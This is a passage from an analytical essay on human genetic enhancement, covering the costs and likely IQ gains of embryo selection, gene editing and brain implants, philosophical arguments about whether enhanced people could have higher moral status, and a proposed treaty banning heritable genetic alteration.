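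IVF is an awkward example for this argument because it became common but never became cheap. Nearly fifty years after the first IVF birth, an American cycle costs $15,000 to $20,000, and patients need 2.5 cycles on average before a viable pregnancy, according to USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?*. Much of that money pays for drugs, minor surgery and skilled staff, whose costs do not fall the way the cost of computing does. Choosing an embryo by its genes requires both sequencing and IVF, so Kurzweil's pattern will probably hold for the sequencing but not for the IVF. Governments could pay for IVF, but the share of cycles funded by Britain's National Health Service fell from 35% in 2019 to 28% in 2024, according to the HFEA, the British fertility regulator.

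Someone who waits ten years for a cheap phone also gets a better one than the early buyers had, and the early buyers can replace theirs, but parents can choose an embryo only once for each child. A child born to poor parents in the decade when only the rich had a technology will still lack its benefits at sixty, however cheap it has become.

Low prices also don't help with positional goods, the economists' term for advantages whose value depends on other people lacking them. Pirie's example is height. If all parents paid for their children to be six feet tall, no child would be taller than the rest. He considers intelligence different because a cleverer population invents and cures more. He is partly right, but companies sell intelligence as an advantage over other people. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, a cofounder of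 the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a child with a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". MIT has a fixed number of places, so if every applicant had this advantage, none of them would be likelier to get in. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) sees in such marketing the competitive pressure on parents that McKibben predicted. Intelligence seems to have both absolute and positional value, so cheap access would spread the absolute benefit but leave the competition for places as fierce as before.

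The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Yesterday's Child* (2019) that if gene editing improves steadily, the children of each period will have better enhancements than those born a little earlier. An edited child would reach adulthood with outdated enhancements and compete for jobs against younger people with newer ones. Sparrow worries that parents and employers would come to see people as they see old models of a product.

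This is a problem for Kurzweil, since the good, cheap version comes too late for everyone already born. It is also a problem for Silver. If enhancements go out of date that fast, the genes a GenRich family bought two generations ago are worth little, and the family has to keep paying for new ones. Its position would then depend much more on its money than on its inherited genes. But Sparrow's argument depends on fast progress, which is hard to achieve when it takes decades to see how an edited child turns out.

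Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, thinks this way of talking treats enhancement too much like a race. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) he compares biological enhancements with older ones such as literacy, numeracy and vaccination. Literacy is worth more when other people can read too, and vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours. Enhancements that make people more productive would also benefit those who lack them, through better medicine, cheaper goods and higher tax revenue. Governments would therefore have a selfish reason to subsidise them, as they do schools. Buchanan doesn't assume this will happen by itself, and with Tony Cole and Robert Keohane he proposed an international institute that would reward inventors for spreading useful innovations and could license an innovation to other producers if it spread too slowly.

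Buchanan argues persuasively that unenhanced people could gain in absolute terms, but that doesn't mean they would gain in standing. Pirie is right that a neighbour's designer daughter might be the doctor who saves one's life, but Silver's Naturals could have excellent doctors and still be a lower class. Literacy took centuries to spread, even though adults can be taught to read. A society could well become both richer and more stratified, and which change mattered more to people would depend on the size of the gap.

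### What choosing among ten embryos can do

The only genetic enhancement on sale in 2026 is embryo selection, in which parents use genetic scores to choose which IVF embryo to implant, without altering its DNA. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA. A company then adds up thousands of small genetic effects into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait that many genes influence. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* dates the announcement of the first baby chosen this way to 2021.

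The most aggressive seller is Nucleus Genomics, a New York company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. In September 2026 it launched a set of models called Vitruvian. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus founder Kian Sadeghi announced them by saying "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too", and offered parents 14 IQ points.

The expected benefit is easy to calculate:

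$$\text{expected gain} = \sigma \times r \times i_n$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread among siblings. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, but brothers and sisters resemble each other, and the standard deviation within a family is only about 10.6. The accuracy of the score is $r$, the correlation between the score and the trait among siblings. Its square is the share of the variation that the score explains, which Nucleus puts at 19%, so $r$ is $\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 0.44. Finally, $i_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $n$ random draws beats the average draw. For ten embryos it is 1.54. Multiplying the three gives

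$$10.6 \times 0.44 \times 1.54 \approx 7$$

Parents who pick the top embryo out of ten can expect about seven IQ points more than if they had picked at random. The company's white paper gives a similar figure. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), the advertised 14.3 points are the expected gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. The advantage over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points. The smaller number is the relevant one because parents without a test would not have deliberately chosen the worst embryo.

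The formula also shows what would make selection more powerful. The table lists the gains, in IQ points, that the formula gives for different numbers of embryos and two levels of accuracy.

| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 4% of sibling variation | Score explains 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 11.6 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain than the one before, but a better score raises it considerably. The difference in scores explains most of the gap between Nucleus's estimate and the earlier scientific one. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (*Cell*, 2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points for a typical cycle with five usable embryos. Nucleus estimates about 5.4 for the same number. The 2019 estimate implies a score that explains about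 4% of the variation among siblings. If the scores really have improved from 4% to 19%, the gain should roughly double, which matches the difference between the two estimates.

Everything therefore depends on the 19% figure. Nucleus supports it with a test of the score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Comparing siblings is the right test because many polygenic scores partly measure where people live and how well-off their parents are. A score that still predicts differences between siblings is measuring something besides family background. One score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only 5% among siblings, according to Emily Merchant of UC Davis.

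There are reasons to discount the 19% figure, though. It includes a correction for the unreliability of the Biobank's test, which covers only verbal and numerical reasoning. The siblings all had European ancestry, and Merchant notes that the education score explains almost nothing among people of colour. Nobody has followed selected children to see how they turn out, so the gain is a prediction based on adults who were conceived in the ordinary way and grew up decades ago.

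An average gain also doesn't guarantee a gain for any particular child. With an accuracy of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were random. Even with ten embryos to choose from, the chosen child would have about a one in four chance of being below the family's average.

The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, made more or less that complaint. On 11 September 2026 it recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), the reviewers reasoned that an average benefit in a large group doesn't show that a test can rank the four or five embryos a real couple has. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. The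 decision came a week before the Vitruvian launch, so it presumably rests on older evidence, but a better score would not remove the objection, because the ranking could be unreliable even if Nucleus is right about the seven points.

Fertility doctors are more hostile. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls polygenic testing "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not offer, even for disease. It considers selection for intelligence or height outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Its practical objections include that many cycles produce so few embryos that there may be nothing to rank, and that IVF carries risks fertile couples would otherwise avoid.

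The committee also warns that one gene can affect several traits, so parents who select for one trait may unknowingly select for another. MeteoWeb cites research linking selection for educational success to more bipolar disorder. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, Metacelsus (2026), a biologist and blogger who is using embryo selection for his own family, thinks people exaggerate this problem. He argues that harmful mutations tend to be bad for everything. Both could easily be true, since most unhealthy variants may well lower intelligence too, with those linked to bipolar disorder as an exception. In that case, parents would do better to look at several scores than to maximise one.

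Jay Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, followed a large group of American baby boomers and found that each additional IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year. On those figures, seven points would be worth roughly $1,600 to $4,300 a year, a welcome gain but too little to create an upper class. Zagorsky found no clear link between IQ and wealth.

The worry is that gains could add up over generations. If a family selected among ten embryos in every generation, and its children always married people from families that did the same, four generations would bring about 28 IQ points, or nearly two standard deviations, which would surely be noticeable. But this would take over a century, and it would require every generation to take part and to have ten good embryos to choose from. Better genetic scores would speed this up only to a limited extent. Nucleus estimates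 that its score already captures about 62% of the effect of common genetic variants on cognitive ability. If so, a score that captured all of it would raise the gain from ten embryos to only about nine points.

### What it costs and who has bought it

Nucleus charged $5,999 when it launched its embryo service in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. NDTV later gave the price as $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, and a patient in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* paid about $10,000. Kurzweil expects prices to fall, and these rose, although a year or so of one company's prices is very little evidence. A couple who needed IVF anyway would pay extra only for the embryo service. A fertile couple who wanted to select an embryo would have to pay for IVF too, and City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the full cost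 at $50,000 to $200,000.

Some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage for their children that others can't, as D'Agostino (2026) rightly says in *Optimized Offspring*, but there are not yet enough of them to form a class. City News Service describes the customers as mostly technology executives, venture capitalists and entrepreneurs from Silicon Valley, and reports an estimate that the number of such children worldwide had reached the hundreds in 2025.

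The number of babies born after embryo selection could grow quickly, because IVF is already common. American clinics reported 100,158 IVF babies in 2024, according to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). That is about 2.8% of the year's 3,628,934 births (HealthDay, 2025). In 2022, IVF accounted for 7.3% of babies in Washington, DC, but less than 1% in Alabama and Arkansas, according to USAFacts. Even if selection had added five IQ points to every IVF baby in 2024, the average for all American newborns that year would have risen by less than a fifth of a point.

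There seems to be ample interest in embryo selection. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two hypothetical embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But a hypothetical choice is free and doesn't involve hormone injections. Most fertile couples will probably keep conceiving in the usual way as long as the alternative is a medical procedure that often fails.

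That could change if human eggs can be made from ordinary blood cells, which a company called Conception, backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, is trying to do. If it succeeds, couples could have a hundred embryos instead of five or ten, without surgery to collect eggs. By the formula, that would raise the gain to nearly 12 points with today's score, and it might make the expensive part of the process cheap. The work is still laboratory research, but its progress is probably a better sign of whether Silver's forecast is coming true than the next improvement in the scores.

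Merchant doubts that embryo screening will produce a genetic divide and worries more about its effect on social institutions. People can act on differences that are small or even imaginary. Parents who have paid for a high score may expect more of the child and spend more on its schooling, and the child may do better for that reason alone. If schools or prospective in-laws began asking for embryo scores, people could start marrying within a class that has very little biological basis.

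### Gene editing and brain implants

Germline editing means altering the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change can be inherited. It could in principle do much more than selection, because it isn't limited to the genes the parents carry. Pirie counts only one case of edited babies so far, by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui in 2018. He disabled a gene in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV, which is arguably an enhancement, since they had no disease to cure. Most of the world's scientists were horrified. Researchers at Columbia University have since edited early human embryos much more precisely, but without producing a baby.

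Enhancing intelligence would take more than precise editing. Sickle cell disease comes from a fault in a single gene, which an editor can target. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, and researchers often don't know which of several neighbouring variants is responsible. An editor would have to make hundreds of accurate changes in one embryo to do much better than a couple who chose among ten embryos, and each change would carry some risk of damage. The synthetic genes in Silver's story would be harder still, because somebody would have to invent them first. Silver allowed about 350 years for the process, which was more realistic than many forecasts.

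Brain implants are further along as medicine than as enhancement. In January 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put its first device into a man with paralysed limbs, who used it to move a cursor and play chess by thought. The implant restored an important ability to him, but a healthy person would undergo brain surgery for roughly what a computer mouse already provides. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) came closer to enhancement. Using electrodes already implanted in epilepsy patients for medical reasons, they stimulated the brain with patterns recorded during successful remembering and improved the patients' memory scores by about a third. The study involved only a handful of people, many of whom had poor memories to begin with, so it doesn't show that the method would help anyone else.

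An implant that raised a healthy adult's abilities would fit Kurzweil's argument much better than embryo selection does. The electronics would get cheaper, latecomers could buy the improved version, and early buyers could upgrade if they were willing to have a second operation. The implant would fit Silver's argument less well, because children don't inherit their parents' implants and the rich would have to buy one for each child to pass on the advantage.

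### Twenty years to grow up

A child whose parents chose the embryo in 2026 will finish university in the late 2040s. The oldest selected children are about six and will turn twenty around 2040, which is the median date that Erdil, the sceptic, gives for the full automation of work. If the AI Futures Project is right, machines will outdo the best human researchers while these children are still learning to read.

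In a related argument about disease, Metacelsus says parents choosing an embryo now should give less weight to a high genetic risk of heart disease, because a boy born in 2027 probably won't fall ill until middle age, when doctors should have much better treatments. Parents could apply the same discount to intelligence. Seven extra IQ points will be valuable in 2047 if employers still pay for human thinking. If machines do most of it by then, the points might still make life more interesting, but they won't raise anyone's income much.

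Silver's classes remain possible over a century or two, since the AI forecasts could be wrong by decades and AI may itself speed up genetics. For people alive now, though, money looks like the more serious source of a hereditary upper class. The Silicon Valley investors who are buying genetic scores for their embryos will also leave their children shares in AI companies, and a child with no selected genes could live very well on those shares.

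## Would enhanced persons have stronger moral claims than the unenhanced?

Hardly anyone thinks that getting rich from shares in an AI company makes a person's life count for more. Enhancement could be different, because it would change the abilities that philosophers usually cite to explain why a person's life counts for more than a sheep's. If those abilities give people their rights, people with much greater abilities might have greater rights.

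One fear is that the enhanced would claim rights they don't have. Fukuyama feared that they might enslave everyone else. Powerful people have claimed such rights before. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) recounts Aristotle's argument that some people lack the capacity for serious deliberation and foresight, and so are natural slaves who need masters to direct them.

The other fear is that the enhanced would really be entitled to more. Courts and voters can resist a false claim to superiority, but if the claim were true, the unenhanced would have no grounds for complaint. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) sets the first fear aside by assuming that the enhanced will treat everyone else exactly as they deserve, but he is still worried about enhancement.

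### The argument for a higher status

Moral status is how much a being's own interests and rights count, morally, in what others may do to it. Supra-personal moral status would be a status higher than an ordinary person's. The argument that enhancement could create it, at the expense of everyone else, has four steps:

1. A being's moral status depends on its mental capacities.
2. Enhancement could raise those capacities without limit.
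3. So enhancement could produce beings with supra-personal moral status.
4. If such beings existed, it would be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people in more circumstances than it is now.

The first premise sounds right when the comparison is with animals. If scientists gave a dog the ability to reason, plan and answer for its actions, the dog would presumably gain the rights of a person. Powell reports in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status* that almost everyone in the debate accepts a case like this.

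But most people don't apply the premise consistently. Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers human beings whose mental capacities never exceed those of the most developed animals. Most people think a surgeon may kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human life, but nobody suggests killing one of these human beings for organs, even to save several others. If mental capacity is what counts, it is hard to see why the two cases differ.

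Moral status might instead depend on belonging to the human species. McMahan doubts that most people believe this either, since many accept abortion and research on embryos. Even if species does matter, that might not help the unenhanced, because enhancement could change people enough to make them a new species, which might rank higher. McMahan also finds it odd to need a biologist to settle a question about moral status.

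Agar defends the second premise by comparing mathematics with English. A speaker could in principle know every word and rule of English, and nobody could know it better, because the language is only what its speakers have made it. Mathematics has no such limit, and Agar thinks practical reasoning, the ability to work out what to do and why, is more like mathematics. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show what enhancement can achieve. Embryo selection offers only a small gain, so the argument is about what would follow if somebody found a far more powerful method.

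### Is personhood the top rank?

Allen Buchanan denies that the third step follows from the first two. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats personhood as a threshold, much like the voting age. People get one vote at eighteen and don't get more as they gain experience. For Buchanan, a person is roughly someone who can give reasons, respond to them, and hold others to account. Anyone who can do this has the full status of a person, and being better at it doesn't raise that status. Someone whose reasoning improved enormously would therefore have the same rights as before.

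This fits how people already think. Some adults reason much better than others, but hardly anyone concludes that it is worse to murder a good reasoner than a bad one. Buchanan also asks what a being would need to reach a higher moral rank. He concedes that people may fail to imagine the answer, but he doesn't find the idea of a higher rank convincing until somebody describes what it would take.

Agar replies that the equality of existing people is compatible with two kinds of threshold. He takes the distinction from the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement makes a difference, while above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A weak threshold resembles the levels at a language school that sorts its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Two intermediate students can differ a good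 deal and still get the same lessons, but a student who improves enough will move up. If all of humanity is in the intermediate class, people would observe exactly the equality that Buchanan describes.

So the present equality of persons can't show that personhood is the highest moral status, nor does it give any reason to believe in a higher one. The school has an advanced class because somebody designed one, but Agar still has to show that morality has anything similar.

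Buchanan's threshold is also hard to defend at its lower edge. Reasoning comes in degrees, so some being must fall just short of personhood while a very slightly better reasoner qualifies. Buchanan says the boundary is fuzzy but has plenty of clear cases on either side. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that this isn't enough, because a vague boundary, where nothing could settle the cases in the middle, can still be arbitrary if there is no good reason to put it in one place rather than slightly lower.

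Suppose reasoning ability runs from 0 to 100, and personhood starts at 50. A being at 49 is almost identical to one at 51, so it would be strange if the second had enormously greater rights. The paper proposes that crossing the line makes only a moderate difference to status, and that any large difference comes mostly from how far apart two beings are. But if distance explains why someone at 60 ranks far above a chimpanzee at 10, it is hard to explain why distance makes no difference between people at 60 and 95. The paper concludes that nobody can coherently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals, and it abandons the second claim.

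That conclusion would be awkward for Buchanan, who wants to keep both beliefs. It would be at least as awkward for anyone who expects the enhanced to rank above everyone else, because the main precedent for such a ranking is people's claim to rank above animals.

### How many lives would justify killing one?

McMahan thinks a second threshold is conceivable. He starts from the usual belief that persons are inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them even for a greater good. If this protection were absolute, no being could have more of it. But most people make exceptions in extreme cases, and McMahan thinks they are right to. An absolute ban on torture, for example, would forbid the mildest torture even to prevent a catastrophe, but permit an act only trivially less bad that falls just outside the definition. So he thinks protection comes in degrees, and that some beings could have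 more of it than people do now.

McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose minds surpass those of ordinary people by more than ordinary people's surpass those of the cleverest animals. Suppose everyone agreed that killing one innocent person is permissible only when there is no other way to prevent the wrongful killing of about 1,000 others. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 supra-persons, or 900, would also be enough to justify killing one ordinary person. Killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

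The example is less convincing than it looks, because McMahan also stipulates that supra-persons live longer and are capable of much greater well-being. Each of them would therefore lose more by dying, which could explain why fewer of them would be enough, without giving them a higher status. People also don't usually reason this way about each other. A healthy twenty-year-old has far more life ahead than someone of eighty, but few would say that killing the older person needs less justification.

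McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvements to existing abilities. But he points out that human self-consciousness and reasoning seem to have emerged from improvements to abilities that animals already had, so further improvement might produce another new kind of ability. He suggests two candidates. One is the strongest kind of free will, which many people believe separates them from animals, though many philosophers believe nobody has it. The other is the ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while still reflecting on them from one's own point of view.

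Both would be remarkable abilities, but it isn't clear why either would make it harder to justify sacrificing someone's life. A person who could feel other people's pain directly might well behave better than anyone alive, yet a saint today has no stronger right to life than a selfish man. Philosophers who deny free will don't usually conclude that people have fewer rights, either. McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing. His better point is that we have a motive to believe there is exactly one important threshold, with all of humanity above it, a view that strikes him as "too congenial to be true". That is a good reason to distrust the intuition behind Buchanan's view, though the view could still be correct.

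McMahan leans towards the first of the four steps, thinks the third is possible but unproven, and accepts a modest version of the fourth.

### Agar's case against creating such beings

Agar accepts all four steps and adds that it would be wrong to create beings with a higher status. To explain why nobody can describe that status, he argues that anyone who properly understood the reasoning that qualifies a being for it could reason that way too, at least haltingly, and would already qualify. People without the status should therefore expect not to understand it. Agar recommends deferring to those who do, much as he accepts on mathematicians' authority that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

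Agar tries to predict what such beings would say, since none exist yet to defer to. Many philosophers recognise at least three levels of moral status: that of rocks, that of animals that can feel but aren't persons, and that of persons. Agar thinks a fourth is likely because there are already three and he sees no limit to how much reasoning can improve. He compares this with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where researchers have to generalise from a single inhabited planet, and says his argument is stronger because it draws on three examples.

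Three levels are very few to generalize from, and one of them is the level of rocks. The levels also differ in kind. Rocks feel nothing, sheep feel but can't give reasons, and people can do both. Each level brings in a new way of mattering, so the pattern suggests a fourth only if there is another new way to matter, which is what Buchanan was asking about.

The case against creating these beings concerns how often they could rightly sacrifice people. In what Agar calls a supreme emergency, a few people may have to die to prevent a disaster, as when workers die to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. A supreme opportunity is a chance to gain a great benefit by sacrificing someone. At present nobody may kill a patient in a medical experiment, however useful the results. Agar suggests that people may have this protection because they can reason, in which case they would keep it whoever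 else existed, or because nobody ranks above them, in which case they would lose it, at least against beings who rank above them.

He prefers the second reason because higher beings already use lower ones for their own benefit. People feed carrots to rabbits and test treatments on rhesus monkeys. Ordinary humans might make ideal laboratory subjects because they would be the closest relatives of the enhanced. They might not get the resulting medicines, since nobody would treat a monkey for Parkinson's disease while human patients were waiting.

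Both explanations fit the evidence about monkeys, because monkeys rank below people and also can't reason as people do. If the ability to reason protects people from experiments, monkeys would lack that protection and ordinary humans would keep it, however clever their descendants became. This weakens the fourth step considerably. But Agar's argument doesn't require certainty. He compares the risk with climate change, where a moderate chance of very bad consequences is enough reason to act. Enhanced beings would have needs that take priority over other people's, and since nobody is obliged to create such beings, he thinks it is better not to create those needs.

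### Could the harm be worth it?

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to Agar's claim that a higher moral status is possible but rejects his conclusion that creating it would be wrong. Agar argues that ordinary people would end up worse off overall, as monkeys have because of humans. Douglas replies that humans frequently mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that his superior beings never mistreat anyone. Douglas thinks the right comparison is with a world in which humans treat animals only in morally justified ways. Animals might do quite well in that world if morality required humans to compensate them for any harm.

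Douglas also argues that a harm can be justified without compensation. He imagines a godlike observer who must decide whether to add humans to a world with only animals. The humans will make the animals' lives worse, but many of the humans will have fulfilling lives. It isn't obvious that the observer should refuse. If the observer may create humans despite the harm to animals, then perhaps people may create superior beings despite the harm to themselves. Existing people might even share in the gain, if they were the ones enhanced.

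The analogy is incomplete because the observer is an outsider, while the people who decide whether to create superior beings would be choosing for others who stand to lose. An inventor who accepts a greater risk of being sacrificed has no obvious right to accept that risk for his neighbours. Douglas's reply to Agar on compensation is therefore stronger than his argument that the harm is outweighed.

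In an earlier article, Douglas argued that Buchanan's answer to the four-step argument fails, but that the argument's practical conclusion fails too. Ordinary people might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm without the overall distribution of immunity becoming worse. In McMahan's example, an ordinary person's protection weakens slightly when the lives at stake are those of supra-persons, and anyone who becomes a supra-person gains protection. Immunity is already very unequal, because animals have so little of it. This answers concerns about the overall distribution, but it offers little comfort to the people who would lose immunity.

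The philosopher Ron Sandler challenges the fourth step more directly in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*. He holds that a being's status comes from its own capacities and relationships, so the unenhanced would keep the status they have now. A reader objected that relative position matters too. If scientists gave most chickens the minds of chimpanzees, the remaining chickens would keep their old status but come last whenever food was scarce. Sandler accepts this and compares it with population growth, which reduces everyone's share of a fixed supply without wronging anyone. But he adds that it is wrong to intentionally create a situation in which some morally considerable beings have to be sacrificed for others. That principle might support Agar's conclusion if Agar is right about what superior beings would be entitled to do.

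### Wikler's raised threshold

The philosopher Daniel Wikler makes an argument that does not depend on enhanced people having a higher moral status. Adults normally govern their own lives, even if other people could make better decisions for them. They lose some of that freedom only if they fall below a threshold of competence, for instance because of a severe cognitive disability. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Wikler argues that this threshold depends on how difficult life is, which the majority largely determines.

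Wikler's example, which Hanson (2009) quotes at length in *Future Incompetence*, is that people with a mild intellectual disability may manage perfectly well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to a city. Their minds haven't changed, but the city suits its quicker majority and is dangerous for them. Others then restrict their rights to protect them. Wikler thinks an enhanced majority could, with humanitarian intentions, do the same to people of ordinary intelligence, and would be entitled to do so.

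Suppose nine in ten people are enhanced, and landlords use a standard lease with 2,000 clauses. The rent changes daily according to forty variables, and a tenant who misreads one of them can lose her savings. Enhanced tenants understand the lease in a few minutes and like it because it saves them money. An unenhanced tenant with a law degree can't work out what she would be agreeing to. Many people today think a guardian should decide for an adult who can't understand even a simple lease and would probably ruin herself by signing one, and by the same reasoning the unenhanced tenant needs a guardian too.

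One reply is that people already sign contracts they don't understand. Hardly anyone could explain all the terms of a mortgage, but borrowers don't lose their rights for that reason. They get advice, or the state bans the worst terms. So failing to understand a contract justifies offering help well before it justifies appointing a guardian. This answers the lease example, but it would be less reassuring if every important decision were equally hard. Someone who needed an adviser for everything, and couldn't tell whether the adviser was any good, would have little control over her decisions even though she kept her rights.

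A second reply comes from classical liberalism. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) argues that liberals can allow competent people to restrict the freedom of the incompetent without allowing the enhanced to restrict the freedom of people with normal minds. The simplest defence of this distinction is to define competence as a fixed minimum, such as being able to form aims, learn from mistakes and understand ordinary choices. Nobody would then become incompetent because a neighbour was enhanced. But a fixed minimum doesn't make the lease any safer, so a liberal who relies on it must be willing to let the lawyer ruin herself. Many liberals would accept that, as they already let people gamble.

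The most promising reply is that the enhanced majority, which made life too difficult for the lawyer, could offer her a simple lease alongside the complicated one. Wikler is right that nobody now supposes less able people have a right to rule out every arrangement that puts them at a disadvantage, but a society can provide a simple option without giving anyone a veto. The burden would be small for leases and perhaps very large for something like road traffic, where everyone has to use the same system. Anyone who demands this for the future unenhanced should also demand it for people with intellectual disabilities today, who already face the problem Wikler describes.

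Hanson calls the argument a great test case for paternalists. People who think their better judgement entitles them to run other people's lives should ask whether they would let someone with a greatly enhanced mind run theirs.

The argument is about restricting people for their own good, so it doesn't easily extend to the vote, which affects everyone. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes how people could lose political influence anyway. Some adults with cognitive disabilities already can't understand democratic institutions well enough to take part. If enhanced people could coordinate in much more sophisticated ways, they might likewise be entitled to introduce a system that ordinary people couldn't follow. The unenhanced might still be able to vote, but without understanding what their votes decided.

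If enhanced people behaved better, the unenhanced could be held to a higher standard. Douglas has argued that people would benefit from having morally enhanced neighbours. *Moral enhancement and those left behind* replies that widespread moral enhancement would make it harder for the unenhanced to earn praise or avoid blame. A man who loses his temper once a month may seem normal now, but he might seem intolerable in a town where nobody else ever does.

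### What follows for policy

None of this gives a hospital, employer or government a reason to rank enhanced people above others in the foreseeable future. Buchanan thinks no amount of enhancement would justify such a ranking. Agar's weak threshold is meant to keep everyone in the existing human range equal, and McMahan's supra-persons would be further above ordinary people than ordinary people are above chimpanzees. The gains from embryo selection are far too small to matter on any of these views.

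The debate does not justify a general ban either. Douglas (2015) rejects the principle that nobody should adopt a policy with a serious risk, whatever its benefits. Refusing enhancement may have serious risks too, such as leaving people less able to deal with pandemics or driving the technology underground. Some enhancements might also correct an injustice, for example by helping adults whom a racist government had kept out of school. Douglas concludes that somebody has to weigh the harms against the benefits, and that governments could prohibit some enhancements and allow others. For Agar's purposes, that would mean watching for enhancements powerful enough to create a new kind of mind.

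Wikler's problem could arise much sooner, because it requires a smaller gap in ability. It does require an enhanced majority, or at least an enhanced group powerful enough to arrange life to suit itself, and children from selected embryos are still far too rare to form one. But life could become too complicated for people even if nobody were enhanced. If AI systems negotiated leases with one another, for example, the lawyer could have the same trouble. A government that wanted to prevent this could start by requiring simple versions of the things everyone needs.

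Equal moral status would still leave some hard choices. Suppose a hospital has one donor heart and two patients. The unenhanced patient would live another 30 years with it, and the enhanced one another 150. A doctor could regard them as equals and still give the heart to the enhanced patient, because that patient would gain more from it. Or she could toss a coin, because equals deserve an equal chance. To choose between these, she would need a theory of what equality requires, which the dispute over thresholds doesn't provide. That theory would also have to explain why people are equals when their abilities already differ so much.

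## What would the law have to decide about enhanced persons?

If a hospital refuses someone a heart transplant, or a race organiser refuses someone entry, a judge has to decide the case under existing rules, without waiting for a theory of equality. George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, wanted the law to intervene much earlier. He doubted that genetically enhanced people could live alongside everyone else, and proposed making it a crime to create them.

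### Annas and the species treaty

In *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*, Annas (2000) writes that the killers in the Crusades, the Spanish conquest of the Americas and the Nazi camps regarded their victims as less than human. Human rights law since 1945 has rested on the opposite belief, that all human beings share the same dignity. Annas fears that genetic engineering would make the old belief look true. Ordinary people would see the "superior" humans as alien and try to control or destroy them, or the superior humans would treat ordinary people as the conquistadors treated the Aztecs. Greater ability might not protect a small minority. In an H. G. Wells story that Annas cites, the people of a valley where everyone is blind decide that a sighted visitor's eyes are a deformity that a surgeon should remove.

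Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) warn in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that enhanced humans might regard ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans who expected this might try to kill them first. They drafted a treaty in response to this fear.

Countries that joined the treaty would ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with a clone, or with an embryo, egg or sperm whose genes had been deliberately altered in a heritable way. They would also have to supervise fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and they could not opt out of individual articles. Annas and colleagues want starting either kind of pregnancy to be an international crime. They concede that such techniques might do some good in extraordinary circumstances, but they want to reverse the burden of proof, so that scientists who want to go ahead must first persuade governments to change the law.

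The draft treaty, which is meant to preserve the human species, makes no exception for preventing disease. It would allow embryo selection, the only genetic enhancement on sale in 2026, because selection doesn't alter anyone's DNA.

Gregory Stock, an advocate of enhancement, thought nobody could enforce such a treaty, because every country would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market. The United Nations' attempt to ban cloning suggests that governments might not even agree on a treaty. Hardly any of them defended cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to shelve a French and German proposal for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In February 2005 the committee eventually backed a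 non-binding declaration. McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* quotes a diplomat who called its wording intentionally ambiguous. Countries disagree about enhancement far more than they did about cloning babies.

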